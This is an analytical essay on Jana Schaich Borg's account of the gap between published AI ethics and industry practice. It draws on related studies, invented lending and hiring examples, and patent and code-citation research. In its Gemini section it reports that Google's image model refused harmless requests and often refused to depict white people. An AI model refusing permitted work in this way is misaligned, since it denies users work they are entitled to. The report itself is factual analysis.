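# Jana Schaich Borg on why published AI ethics rarely reaches practice, and where to invest

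## What Schaich Borg argues

In *Four investment areas for ethical AI* (2021), a commentary in the journal *Big Data and Society*, Jana Schaich Borg of Duke University argued that the large literature on AI ethics had changed few products. She called this problem the publication-to-practice gap, meaning the distance between what AI ethics researchers publish and what the makers of AI products do. AI ethics is the study of how to build and use AI in ways that respect values such as fairness, privacy and transparency.

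Schaich Borg is an associate research professor in Duke's Social Science Research Institute. According to Duke University, she uses neuroscience and computational modelling to study social decisions. She has also spent years working in the field she criticises, on projects to build moral judgment into AI. Her publications, listed on Duke's *Jana Schaich Borg* page, include a 2025 study of whether simple AI models can capture how people decide who should receive a kidney.

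Schaich Borg is the sole author of the 2021 article, which argues for where money and effort should go rather than reporting an empirical study. This account is based on the article's published abstract and her other writing.

### Principles and tools

In Schaich Borg's view, two responses to unethical AI had dominated. One was to write ethical AI principles, which state the values that AI should respect. Google's principles, for example, include "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias". *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova, Ayesh and colleagues, 2021) reports that dozens of firms, along with governments and nongovernmental organisations, had produced such documents by 2020.

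The other response was to build technical tools, meaning software and methods that address one part of a principle. A well-known example is AI Fairness 360, an open-source package that IBM released in 2018. An engineer runs it on a data set or a model's decisions, and it computes several measures of bias between groups. Tools were also plentiful. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 review that had already found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI, the usual industry name for this work.

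A made-up case shows how a company can have both an ethical commitment and the technical tools and still sell the same product. A bank has publicly promised to avoid reinforcing bias, and its engineers have a working bias toolkit. Its lending model decides on 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. That makes 52 approvals in group A (48 plus 4) and 38 in group B (32 plus 6).

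An engineer runs the toolkit and finds a 14-point gap in approval rates. Another measure shows no gap, because people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group. The bank's principle has no rule for which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. The engineer cannot delay the launch and the product manager has a deadline, so the model launches unchanged. Everyone involved could still truthfully say that the bank has a fairness principle and measures bias.

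The bank had not decided what the number should be or made anyone responsible for acting on it, so a better toolkit would not have helped. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, was among those who saw the first problem at the time, warning in August that stating values and general principles is only a first step.

### The 2021 argument

Schaich Borg starts with data. An AI system needs big data (very large data sets) to be accurate, and big data gets most of its value from the AI that uses it. In practice the two are hard to separate, and so are their effects on society. She concludes that unethical uses of AI are a big data problem, "at least to some degree". This step isn't essential to the rest of her argument, but it gives people who work with data a reason to keep reading, even if they might have thought AI ethics was someone else's concern.

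Her argument depends much more on her next premise, because if it is false, there is no gap between published AI ethics and practice to close. She holds that there is mounting evidence that principles and tools have little impact on the AI that people create in practice, "sometimes in very public ways". This claim is empirical, and patents, code repositories and interviews with practitioners all provide relevant evidence.

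She argues that society can invest in four areas to close the gap. Because each depends on the others, society has to address them together. She expects this to require iteration, compromise and collaboration across disciplines. The abstract doesn't name the four areas, and readers can't safely infer them from her later advice to organisations.

Even without the names of the four areas, the claim that they are interdependent has consequences for anyone who funds only one. Suppose each area has a score between 0 and 1, all four now stand at 0.2, and a funder can afford to add 0.8 in total. If the areas contribute separately, so that the overall result is the average of the four scores, it makes no difference where the money goes. Raising one area to 1 gives an average of 0.4, and so does raising all four to 0.4. But if each area is worth little without the others, the overall result might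 instead be the product of the four scores. Raising one area to 1 then gives 0.008, while raising all four to 0.4 gives 0.0256, more than three times as much for the same money.

The numbers are invented, and multiplication is an extreme way to model dependence. Schaich Borg does not commit to a formula. But if the second case is close to the truth, a funder who can support only one area should first find out who is paying for the other three, and should probably choose whichever is furthest behind. The funder should also expect modest results and not take them as proof that the area was unimportant.

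That last piece of advice reveals a weakness in the claim. Schaich Borg would predict that a programme in only one area will achieve little, so its failure cannot count against the claim. A fair test would have to compare organisations or countries that invested in one area with others that spread a similar sum over all four, and this would be expensive to arrange.

### The comparison with medicine and ecology

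A year later, Schaich Borg (2022) returned to the gap in *The AI field needs translational Ethical AI research*, a commentary in *AI Magazine*. She describes principles as a first wave of responses and technical tools as a second, and argues that both have had "only a limited impact" on the daily practices of the people who make and use AI. She now draws a precedent from medicine and ecology, where researchers also found that their discoveries were not reaching the practices and products people use. Those fields invested heavily in subfields that gathered evidence on how to get from the laboratory to a solution people adopt. She concludes that the AI research community has a "moral duty" to invest in its own subfield, Translational Ethical AI, which would work out how practitioners can use the published tools in live, customer-facing systems.

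In her 2021 commentary, Schaich Borg argues that society should invest. In 2022 she places the duty on AI researchers, because they have the expertise, the political leverage and the responsibility. She also narrows the task. Translational Ethical AI, as she describes it, starts with the published tools and looks for ways to get them adopted.

The comparison with medicine partly holds. A drug for high blood pressure does nothing for a patient whose clinic never prescribes it, and finding out why clinics do not prescribe it is a separate research question, with methods and results that the drug's inventors would never have found. The same is plausibly true of a bias toolkit.

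The comparison with medicine begins to weaken over what counts as success. Doctors agree that the drug should lower blood pressure, and they can measure whether it does. In the bank's case, the two measures of fairness gave opposite results for the same model, and further measurement won't settle which one matters. The review *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek and colleagues, 2025) lists five reasons why guidelines fail to affect practice, including the difficulty of selecting and reconciling values and the difficulty of turning success into a usable metric. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), which compares principles with their implementation, also reports a lack of proper metrics for evaluating whether anyone applies the principles.

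The dispute persists even when everyone means well. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in police work, business, research and support for survivors. The interviewees broadly share a goal, but they reached different judgments about what acting responsibly required, depending on their profession and institution. Some features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work. People therefore disagree about whether a system that flags more advertisements is an improvement, since it may find more victims but also put more people who are not victims under surveillance.

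Schaich Borg could partly reply by pointing to ecology, where people also dispute outcomes. Schiff and colleagues discuss AI that picks sites for planting trees by how much carbon the forest would store, and point out that such a system could ignore endangered species or how indigenous groups use the land. If ecologists can study how to put their findings into practice while people disagree about what a forest is for, disagreement about fairness need not stop AI researchers from doing the same. They can ask whether a team used a tool, and whether the result changed a decision, without first settling what fairness is.

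Wide use of an ethics tool doesn't show that the tool is beneficial. Medicine has good reason to promote a drug once trials have shown that it works, but that step is mostly missing for ethics tools. Schiff and colleagues conclude that researchers have arguably not tested the tools enough to know which are effective and in which contexts. A translational subfield that skipped this testing could succeed at getting tools adopted even if they did no good. The medical precedent is a sound argument for studying how to get tools into practice, but it doesn't establish which tools should be used. For some tools, the answer will depend on a choice between values, which trials can't settle.

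### Incentives, disciplines and where to start

Schaich Borg was one of several people trying at the time to explain why published AI ethics rarely reaches practice. Daniel Schiff, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and four co-authors gave five explanations in the first version of their paper, *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), and six in the version of June 2021. The explanation they put first in 2021, which had not had its own heading in 2020, was that companies' incentives do not line up well with responsible uses of AI.

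Schiff and colleagues report that the harshest critics accuse firms of ethics washing, which means publishing principles to win trust and avoid scrutiny. Schiff and colleagues prefer a more charitable reading. They argue that a company is a set of competing coalitions, and that its motives mix real ethical concern with profit and public relations. Even so, a firm that puts profit and legal risk first may never build the processes or culture its staff would need to weigh social harms against sales.

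Their account of the divide between disciplines is the most useful part for understanding the bank. An engineer who reads "fairness" in a company policy will pick a plausible metric, apply it and report the choice openly. This conscientious work can still overlook how a judge or a loan officer will use the system, or what happens when the company moves it to a place unlike the one its data came from. Social scientists tend to make the opposite mistake. They know that justice is complex and politically contested, and may propose reforms to the whole economic system, but the engineer has to put some definition of justice into the code. Nobody ends up responsible for the wider questions, because engineers expect executives or compliance staff to handle them, and any ethicists the company consults may have no real say.

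The remaining explanations are that AI's effects are more complex than people assume, that organisations manage knowledge about those effects badly, and that there are too many tools for anyone to sort through. The last complicates the case for Translational Ethical AI, because a practitioner facing 106 tools may need somebody to discard most of them. Schiff and colleagues favour impact assessment, in which a company analyses possible harms, consults the people its system affects and measures what happens to them. Their model is IEEE 7010, an engineering standard they helped develop for assessing effects on human well-being. They illustrate it with a hypothetical forestry company, so they offer little evidence that it would close the gap.

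David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, used vocabulary closer to Schaich Borg's. In April 2022, some months before her second commentary appeared, he gave a lecture called *AI Ethics as Translational Ethics* (Danks, 2022). He divided existing work into principles, ethical algorithms and rules for how a system should behave, and argued that each approach is basic research on a single component. In his summary, principles leave out practice, algorithms leave out technology, and behaviours leave out ethics. Like Schaich Borg, he borrowed from translational medicine, but he took from it a need for two kinds of work, one that adapts existing knowledge from ethics and computer science and another that invents new practices and methods. He grouped the interventions under four headings of his own, people, processes, policies and partnerships,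 which are not connected to Schaich Borg's four areas.

Schaich Borg and Danks differ most over where to start. Schaich Borg starts with the tools published in journals and asks how to get them into products, while Danks wants to start with how people design, develop and deploy AI and work out guidance from there. In a later talk, *Data Policy as Translational Ethics*, Danks (2023) objected that principles come with no procedure for resolving conflicts between them. He proposed policies that develop from actual practices and support the principles without being translated from them. The bank could use such a policy, for instance one that specifies who chooses the fairness measure and at what stage.

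Later fieldwork gives his starting point some support. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, studied three startups that were working out their principles and practices, and found that the idea of bridging a gap between the two did not fit. The startups revised both together, in no fixed order, as their values changed. Three young companies that care about ethics are a small and favourable sample, and a large firm that has already published its principles may fit Schaich Borg's account much better. Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap*, also doubt that ethics can move only from principles to practice. They argue that putting principles into practice takes joint reflection that includes subject-matter experts, and infrastructure to support it.

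Incentives are a harder problem for Schaich Borg than the choice of starting point. A company can know how to put a fairness tool into production and still decline because the delay would cost it money. Danks partly addresses this, since his policies include smarter regulation and improved incentives. Schaich Borg gives the duty to researchers partly because of their political leverage, and they would need that leverage more than their expertise when a company has a commercial reason to leave its product alone.

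## What she advises organisations to do

Schaich Borg addressed her 2021 commentary to society and her 2022 one to AI researchers. In 2024 she wrote *Moral AI and How Organisational Leaders Can Get There* for people who run companies. It appeared in the newsletter of CogX, which runs a technology festival. The article does not restate the four areas but gives leaders a series of steps to take inside their own organisations.

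She opens with figures that give leaders a commercial reason to read on. In one poll from the start of 2024, only 35% of Americans trusted AI businesses to do the right thing. In another, 15% trusted companies to develop AI responsibly. She adds that 36% of organisations interviewed in 2022 had faced legal challenges, or lost revenue, customers or employees, because of AI bias.

### Why compliance and tools are not enough

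Schaich Borg argues that leaders won't solve the problem by handing it to the compliance team, which keeps the company within the law, or to engineers with fairness tools. Her example is Google, which has an elite compliance team and created many of the fairness tools itself.

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon posted pictures it had made of a female Pope, Black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi period, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The tool also often refused to depict white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

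Schaich Borg presumed that Google had over-corrected for other biases, and Google's account supports this. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would return more than one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

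She writes that the episode cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than $70 billion, but that figure should be used with caution. It matches a one-day fall of up to 4.4% in the share price, which Fox Business reported in *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces 'Clear and Present Danger' of Falling Short in AI* (2024) puts the one-day loss at $80 billion. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* gives a loss of $96.9 billion, or 5.4%, over several days, while the S&P 500 index lost only 0.3%.

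The wider market doesn't explain the fall in Alphabet's value, but shareholders' losses were on paper and did not last. Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day* put the company's value in July 2026 at $3.889 trillion, more than twice its value after the Gemini episode, even though the shares had just had their largest one-day loss ever. Bloomberg Law also linked the 2024 sell-off to investors' doubts about whether Google could get AI right, which is a worry about competence as much as morals.

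The case is better evidence about organisations than about money. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "structural changes" and improved launch processes as well as technical work. That April, in *Building for our AI future*, he announced that Google was moving its responsible AI researchers closer to the teams that build the models and standardising launch requirements for AI features. Google evidently thought its organisation was partly at fault. Still, a wider set of test prompts might have caught the problem without any change in leadership. Schaich Borg could reply that someone would first have had to decide when showing a range of people is the right answer, and a toolkit doesn't make that decision.

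### The steps

Schaich Borg traces many of AI's unethical outcomes to company practices and cultures. She says employees have largely had to make hard ethical decisions on their own, such as what kind of fairness to aim for. They want leaders to make some of those decisions, take responsibility for them and write down which values should guide a team when priorities conflict.

She tells leaders to begin by surveying staff about what helps and hinders them in putting ethical goals into practice. Employees should be able to answer anonymously, and their answers should guide everything that follows. If engineers already understand bias but have no time to deal with it, for example, the company would learn that they don't need another course on it.

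Schaich Borg next advises organisations to set up a channel through which anyone, at any level of seniority, can raise a concern about a product. Leaders should encourage people to use it and should report back on how the company dealt with each issue. They should also work with technical teams to fit ethics reviews into agile development, a way of making software in short cycles with frequent releases. Ideally, the first review should happen as soon as anyone considers the project, and others should follow at regular intervals. She wants the company to find moral problems before launch, while it can still change the product. In the bank example, the product manager already had a deadline when the engineer found the gap in approval rates.

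The fourth step is training in what she calls moral systems thinking. This is the skill of solving ethical problems inside organisations, where pressures compete, facts are uncertain and colleagues have different moral outlooks. An engineer can know a lot about bias but not know how to persuade a sales director to delay a launch. Schaich Borg doubts that isolated online modules are enough to teach this skill. She thinks people learn it through practice, feedback and failure, so the company has to let them make mistakes while keeping those mistakes from reaching customers.

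She would have a chief learning officer design this training, even if the company has to create the post and pay for the officer's graduate study. She also suggests paying for engineers to study ethics and for compliance staff and social scientists to study engineering. She would train product managers and engineering managers first, because they usually determine how day-to-day work is done. Google has tried something similar. Josh Linkner's *Building an Ethical Culture of Innovation* describes more than 50 "Moral Imagination" workshops that Benjamin Lange and colleagues ran for its engineering and product teams.

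As a last step, she proposes measures of ethical performance, or "Moral AI KPIs" (key performance indicators). Employees report "time and time again" that financial goals take precedence, whatever their leaders say about ethics. Managers would therefore use the new measures alongside the existing ones to judge products and decide pay and promotion. The new measures should also count towards leaders' own pay.

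### An invented example: screening CVs

Suppose a software company plans a product that selects job applicants for interview from their CVs. At the first ethics review, someone asks what "fair" will mean. Schaich Borg told the careers platform herCAREER that there are more than 20 official definitions of fairness. She asked whether gender fairness in recruitment means equal access or giving women an advantage to make up for past discrimination. On her advice, the company's leaders choose the definition, and they record their reasons. They decide that equally strong candidates should have an equal chance of an interview, whatever their sex.

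In a trial, 800 men and 200 women apply, and the product selects 100 people. The applicants include 80 strong men and 20 strong women. The product selects all the strong men but misses eight of the strong women, because it marks down career breaks. A junior tester notices this and uses the reporting channel. The product manager, who has practised this kind of conversation, tells the sales team that the launch will be late.

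Suppose the leaders had tied bonuses to the gap between the shares of men and women selected. The team could spend two months repairing how the model treats career breaks, or it could take a shortcut and replace the eight lowest-ranked men on the list with the next eight women in the model's ranking.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Strong men selected | Strong women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
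| Original model | 88 of 800 (11%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Shortcut | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Repaired model | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |

The shortcut closes the gap and earns the full bonus. But the model still marks candidates down for career breaks, so the eight extra women are weaker candidates with unbroken careers, and the eight strong women still get no interview. A compliance team might block the shortcut, depending on local law, but anyone who got it past them would still earn the bonus.

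A better measure would be the share of each group's strong candidates that the product selects. It would take more work, because someone would have to read the rejected CVs and judge who was strong.

### The last chapter of *Moral AI*

The applicants have no say in any of this. Schaich Borg addresses this problem in *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024), which she wrote with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. She recommends the book to leaders who want a fuller set of actions. According to a review by Guimarães (2025), the three authors use the last chapter to call for reliable ways to gather the views of everyone a product might affect, with information flowing in both directions. They admit this is an enormous task, since some AI products could affect almost anyone.

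Guimarães calls for action in five fields: spreading the technology, organisational practices, education, civic participation and public policy. The article for leaders deals mostly with organisational practices and education.

The chapter explains in more detail why good intentions get lost. According to Szczęch's Polish-language review in *Sztuczna Inteligencja* (2025), the chapter points out that ethics principles are not law and that AI developers lack training in decisions with moral consequences. Developers are also under pressure to make something profitable quickly. Once the product is out, they extend it instead of going back to fix its ethical problems. Guimarães adds that engineers often receive an algorithm as a ready-made package and never speak to the people who developed it. Even when teams meet, their professional vocabularies differ so much that they may not notice what they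 have failed to pass on.

Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics programme at the University of Texas, says the chapter also discusses getting companies to take their ethics codes seriously and changing the "fail fast and fail often" attitude common in AI start-ups. Failing fast means releasing early and learning from mistakes, which is harder to defend when those mistakes harm other people. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), cites research on start-up developers who had ethical concerns but set them aside because they were only building a prototype. Early versions influence the final product, so this supports Schaich Borg's advice to hold the first review at the start. The book also recommends extending training to data scientists, designers, marketers and executives, and drawing on behavioural ethics, the study of how people actually make moral decisions.

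Reviewers disagree about how much the book achieves. Ethics Unwrapped calls the last chapter "a very useful contribution". Szczęch agrees that it contains practical proposals but finds most of the book superficial. Szczęch also can't tell who the book is for, since the last chapter addresses AI developers, who don't need the basic introduction to AI in the first. None of the three reviewers mentions a company that has tried the proposals.

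### Power, cost and targets

Ruster offers the best support for Schaich Borg's emphasis on organisations. Ruster uses a framework with four places to intervene: a model's parameters, the processes around it, the rules and incentives governing those processes, and the overall purpose. Technical approaches act on the first two. The barriers to responsible AI that Ruster found in the literature, such as company culture and employees' lack of power, occur at all four. Schaich Borg's performance measures and reporting channel act on incentives and the flow of information, which a bias toolkit doesn't change. Ruster synthesises existing research and doesn't test remedies, so whether these steps would work remains an open question.

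In one of the studies Ruster discusses, software engineers could already identify a wide range of ethical concerns without any checklist or set of principles, but they lacked the power to act. Some feared for their income or future jobs, and others needed to keep their jobs to stay in the country. This is awkward for Schaich Borg because training won't remove those fears. She asks for anonymity in the survey but doesn't mention it for the reporting channel, where it may matter more. The junior tester in the CV example might well have kept quiet if she had depended on a work visa.

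Schaich Borg concedes that the changes will probably need "substantial investment". A survey and a reporting channel are cheap, but most start-ups can't afford a new executive and several graduate degrees. She answers that customers will eventually stop buying from companies they distrust. The Gemini case is weak support for that, because Alphabet recovered. The argument is weaker still for the CV company, because its customers are employers, not the rejected applicants who may distrust its product.

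The performance measures are the most promising part of her advice and the easiest to get wrong. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) found that staff in technology companies were rewarded for frequent product launches, while the results of ethics work were hard to prove or quantify. A company in that position will be tempted to reward whatever it can count. Szczęch reports that *Moral AI* itself acknowledges there is no generally accepted measure of moral impact. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites research in which companies' privacy programmes met the rules superficially but failed to protect consumers, which is a warning for ethics measures too. Ruster also describes organisations that tried to correct bad incentives but made the new ones so rigid that they demotivated people.

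Schaich Borg wants product and engineering managers to help write the measures. They know the work, so the measures should be realistic, but their bonuses would then depend on targets they helped set. She doesn't discuss gaming the measures in the article, but her other steps offer some protection against it, because a regular review or a tester's report could expose the shortcut in the CV example.

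Her advice also depends on leaders who are part of the problem. They have to start every step she recommends, but they answer to shareholders for the financial goals that crowd out ethics. She tries to make starting easier by telling them that nobody expects moral perfection, only honest effort and responsibility for mistakes. Tying their pay to ethical measures would change their incentives more directly, but the companies that need this most are the least likely to volunteer. She doesn't expect persuasion to be enough. She told herCAREER that regulation will always be too slow and never sufficient, but that without it "there is no chance".

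## What patents and code repositories show

All of Schaich Borg's advice rests on her claim that published AI ethics has had little impact on the AI people build. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs tried to measure that impact by tracing the use of responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022 in patents and public code. Their results describe the years before chatbots became mass products, so they can't show how much companies use ethics research now.

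They chose patents and code because both leave structured records. A patent lists the earlier work it cites, including research papers. A code repository is an online folder that holds a project's software, in this case on the website GitHub.

### How the study worked

Septiandri and colleagues began with about 190,000 papers from leading computer science venues. They added 950 from the two main conferences on responsible AI and another 57,754 with public code. After removing papers from before 2015 and items such as surveys and tutorials, they had 174,705 left.

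The researchers picked out papers on responsible AI using keywords from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They dropped the vaguest keywords, such as "accuracy", and added others on sustainability and governance, for a total of 25. A language model then turned each keyword and each paper's abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a paper can match "fairness" without containing the word. The researchers kept the 1% of papers that matched best.

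They studied 1,747 papers, which is one per cent of 174,705. The cut-off determined that number, so it is not an estimate of how much responsible AI research exists. They made the cut-off strict to keep out irrelevant papers, but at least one doubtful case got through. The sustainability papers that patents cite include "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", which is mainly about the cost of maintaining software.

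The keywords are also a problem, because researchers and policymakers may use the same words with different meanings. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gave this warning in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*. They had searched 2.3 million AI publications for terms from the same framework.

Septiandri and colleagues next looked for their papers in the reference lists of 15 million US patents. They accepted a match when the titles were nearly identical and the authors' names agreed. To find code, they used Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to GitHub repositories.

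The delay between a paper and its first patent citation is harder to measure, because no patent had cited most of the papers by the time the data ended. Leaving those papers out would make the delay look too short. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after treatment, avoids this by including every paper and tracking it until its first patent citation or the end of the data.

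Suppose there are ten papers, and a patent cites one of them in its first year, so 90% are still uncited. Four of the others are too new to have data beyond that year, so they drop out of the calculation. In the second year, a patent cites one of the remaining five, so 80% of those five are still uncited. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, so an estimated 28% of papers are cited by a patent within two years. Simply counting two cited papers out of ten would have given 20%.

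### Results by topic

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All topics | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

Sixty-three papers are in both groups, so 894 (51.2%) reached a patent, a repository or both. Accountability comes last on both measures. This is plausible, because research on who should answer for a system's decisions is hard to turn into code or claim as an invention. Privacy research often produces techniques that a company can patent.

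The ethics papers that patents cite are mostly well known. They averaged 329 academic citations each, compared with 33 for the rest. Inventors may only come across ethics research once it is well known, but older papers have also had more time to be cited in both patents and academic papers.

Schaich Borg expects progress to require collaboration across disciplines, though citation patterns don't show that mixing fields helps a paper reach practice. The papers that reached patents or code tended to cite unusual combinations of venues, such as a machine learning conference alongside a computer security one. This is consistent with her view, but Septiandri and colleagues say that responsible AI papers generally do this.

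They report that papers take more than eight years on average to be cited in a patent. The earliest papers date from 2015 and the patents end in 2022, so the data can't follow any paper for much more than eight years. The figure probably means that fewer than half of the papers would have been cited by the end of the period. It doesn't show that a typical paper is first cited in its ninth year, and many papers may never be cited. The abstract gives the delay as "up to 8 years", which is a maximum rather than an average.

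Papers reach a repository in about one year, but fairness and accountability papers can take more than five. This difference may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers use as their threshold the point where a paper is more likely than not to have a repository. Authors who share their code often do so around the time they publish. If 53% of privacy papers have code and nearly all of it appears at publication, privacy passes the threshold within a year. Fairness, at 47%, would pass it only after more papers added code, which would take years, even though almost as many fairness papers had code from the start.

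### Problems with the counts

The repository share is too high to represent the field, because Septiandri and colleagues added tens of thousands of papers they already knew had code. Suppose 30 of 100 papers have public code. Adding 30 more that all have code raises the share from 30% to 46%, although nobody has used any more research. The researchers also dropped papers with fewer citations than years since publication. In their data, papers with repositories average more than twice as many citations as papers without, so this step probably raised the share further.

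A repository may also contain only the authors' own code. At least half of the papers on Papers With Code that have a repository have only one, as would be expected if authors post their code and nobody builds on it. In the survival analysis, a repository counts from its first star (a bookmark) or fork (a copy), either of which a student can make in a few seconds.

The study is also inconsistent about how responsible AI compares with other fields. According to the text, about 16.9% of computer vision papers and 18.7% of language processing papers went into patents or repositories, and the rates for responsible AI are lower. But the study's table gives a rate of 51.2% for responsible AI, roughly three times as high. Responsible AI's patent share alone is lower than the comparison figures, but those figures cover both patents and code, according to the text. The text and table also disagree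 on smaller numbers, such as the count of sustainability papers (111 in the text, 115 in the table), so they may come from different runs of the analysis.

The paper doesn't explain the conflict, which matters for Schaich Borg's case. Septiandri and colleagues suggest the lower rates could mean that "more translational work is needed", which is also her conclusion. Until someone reconciles the figures, this comparison can't support or refute her case.

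### What a patent citation means

Patents are closer to commerce than public code, but a patent's citation of a paper doesn't show that anyone used the research in a product. An inventor may cite the paper only as background, and a company may never build the invention. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by purpose but gave up because the available methods were too unreliable.

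In a larger study, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026), Ahmed, Das and colleagues examined whether patents neglect responsible AI in particular. They matched millions of papers from 2010 to 2022 with more than 32 million patent citations. One of their examples is an IBM patent for detecting unintended bias in chatbots, which cites a paper on the ethics of dialogue systems.

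Ahmed and colleagues conclude that industry patents rarely draw on responsible AI research. Patents cited 396 university papers on responsible AI, compared with 15,236 on conventional AI. For company papers, the figures were 88 and 7,532.

The raw counts don't show neglect, because responsible AI is a small field. The university figures give a ratio of 2.6%. Elsewhere in the study, Ahmed and colleagues use 2.5% as a reference line for the number of responsible AI papers relative to conventional ones. If universities publish at about that ratio, patents cite their responsible AI research roughly in proportion to its volume. The ratio for company papers is lower, at 1.2%, but companies also publish relatively less of this research. A fair comparison would need the share of each kind of paper that patents cite.

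Their results for AI patents alone look worse for responsible AI, with 17 university papers against 1,949 on conventional AI. But that set of patents ends in 2018, when the conferences devoted to responsible AI had just begun.

IBM, Microsoft and Google cite responsible AI research most often in their patents, and they also publish a lot of it. Ahmed and colleagues think doing research helps a company absorb other people's findings, though large companies also file many patents, which could explain some of the pattern. If doing research does help, Schaich Borg's Translational Ethical AI would be most useful to companies without responsible AI researchers. Of the 519 companies in the study that had published any AI research, about two-thirds had published nothing on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues also point to evidence that companies' responsible AI papers may serve regulatory or reputational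 purposes more than product development.

Patents also miss a good deal of practice. They don't record IBM's release of AI Fairness 360, for example, or the software company SAP's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that reads an ethics paper and cancels a harmful product has nothing to patent. Companies also change how much they patent for reasons unrelated to ethics. Septiandri and colleagues note that IBM stopped pursuing patent leadership in 2020, so a later fall in its citations wouldn't mean it had lost interest in ethics.

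### Who uses the code

Two studies from 2025 looked at whether people use public fairness tools and whether anyone maintains them. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that mention any of 13 fairness libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They found 1,885 candidates. Many never ran the library's code or only matched its name, and the researchers kept 204 after checking.

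Some of those 204 repositories were for learning and exploration, and others dealt with real-world problems. Das and colleagues excluded real-world projects with only one contributor, so they probably missed some practical uses. Their strict check still let in a project that used a fairness library only to convert data, which has no effect on fairness. But the 204 also include PyCaret, a general machine learning library that other developers build on, so a single repository can sometimes bring a fairness tool to many users. Companies keep most of their product code private, so a GitHub search can't find it.

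Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, collected 62 open-source fairness tools and found that only 32% had received a code change within the past year. A simple tool may not need yearly changes, but a company would take a risk by building a product on software that nobody repairs. Maintenance is therefore a better sign of practical value than the existence of a repository, though it doesn't show who uses the tool.

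### Research that reaches law

Ethics research can also affect products through law. Septiandri and colleagues report that the draft of the EU's AI Act referred to datasheets and model cards, which researchers had proposed. A datasheet records how someone collected a data set and what it is suitable for, and a model card gives similar information about a trained model. A law can require such documents from companies that would never have read the papers, and that influence would not appear in patents or repositories.

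Researchers could look for more cases in Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that since 2019 has recorded the research they cite. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) cautions that these citations may show attention only from the people who write policy documents, not from policymakers. Deoda and Natani's *Tracing the Moving Target* instead tracks how AI ethics concepts appear in and disappear from EU legal and policy texts between 2018 and 2025. This method can show when "transparency" enters a text, but not whether it came from a research paper, a lobbyist or an older law.

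### A better measure

The bank in the earlier example would do well on most of these measures, even though its lending model launched unchanged. If its engineer had put the code online, the bank would have added a repository that actually used a fairness toolkit.

Researchers could get a better measure by sampling AI systems that companies have launched and recording whether each team used an ethics tool, when it did so, who saw the result and what they changed. They would also need to follow the people each system affects, since a change can fail to help them. Including products that companies delayed or cancelled would be just as important, because a sample of launches alone would miss some of the strongest effects of ethics work.

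DataGovHub, a research group at George Washington University, describes an analysis that already starts from products. It covers whether the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok carry out the principles they publish. The analysis draws partly on the companies' own websites, which are better evidence of what a company promises than of what its engineers do.

The regular ethics reviews that Schaich Borg recommends would produce much of the missing evidence if companies recorded them and let outsiders see the records. Companies have little reason to volunteer records of harms they knew about, so a regulator might have to require access. Without that access, researchers mostly depend on what the people who build AI are willing to tell them.

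## What practitioners and company cases show

Many researchers have asked the people who build AI how they handle ethics, and the answers describe much that doesn't appear in patents or public code. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 of these studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They searched for peer-reviewed work published between 2018 and August 2025 and kept only studies with participants from industry. The earliest studies are from 2019, so the review covers the years just before Schaich Borg's 2021 commentary as well as those since.

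### What interviews can and can't show

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Some combined methods, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Interviews are a good way to find obstacles. An engineer can explain that the launch date left two days for fairness testing, which no public record would show. But interviews can't show that a tool or training course improved products, because the engineer doesn't know what would have happened without it.

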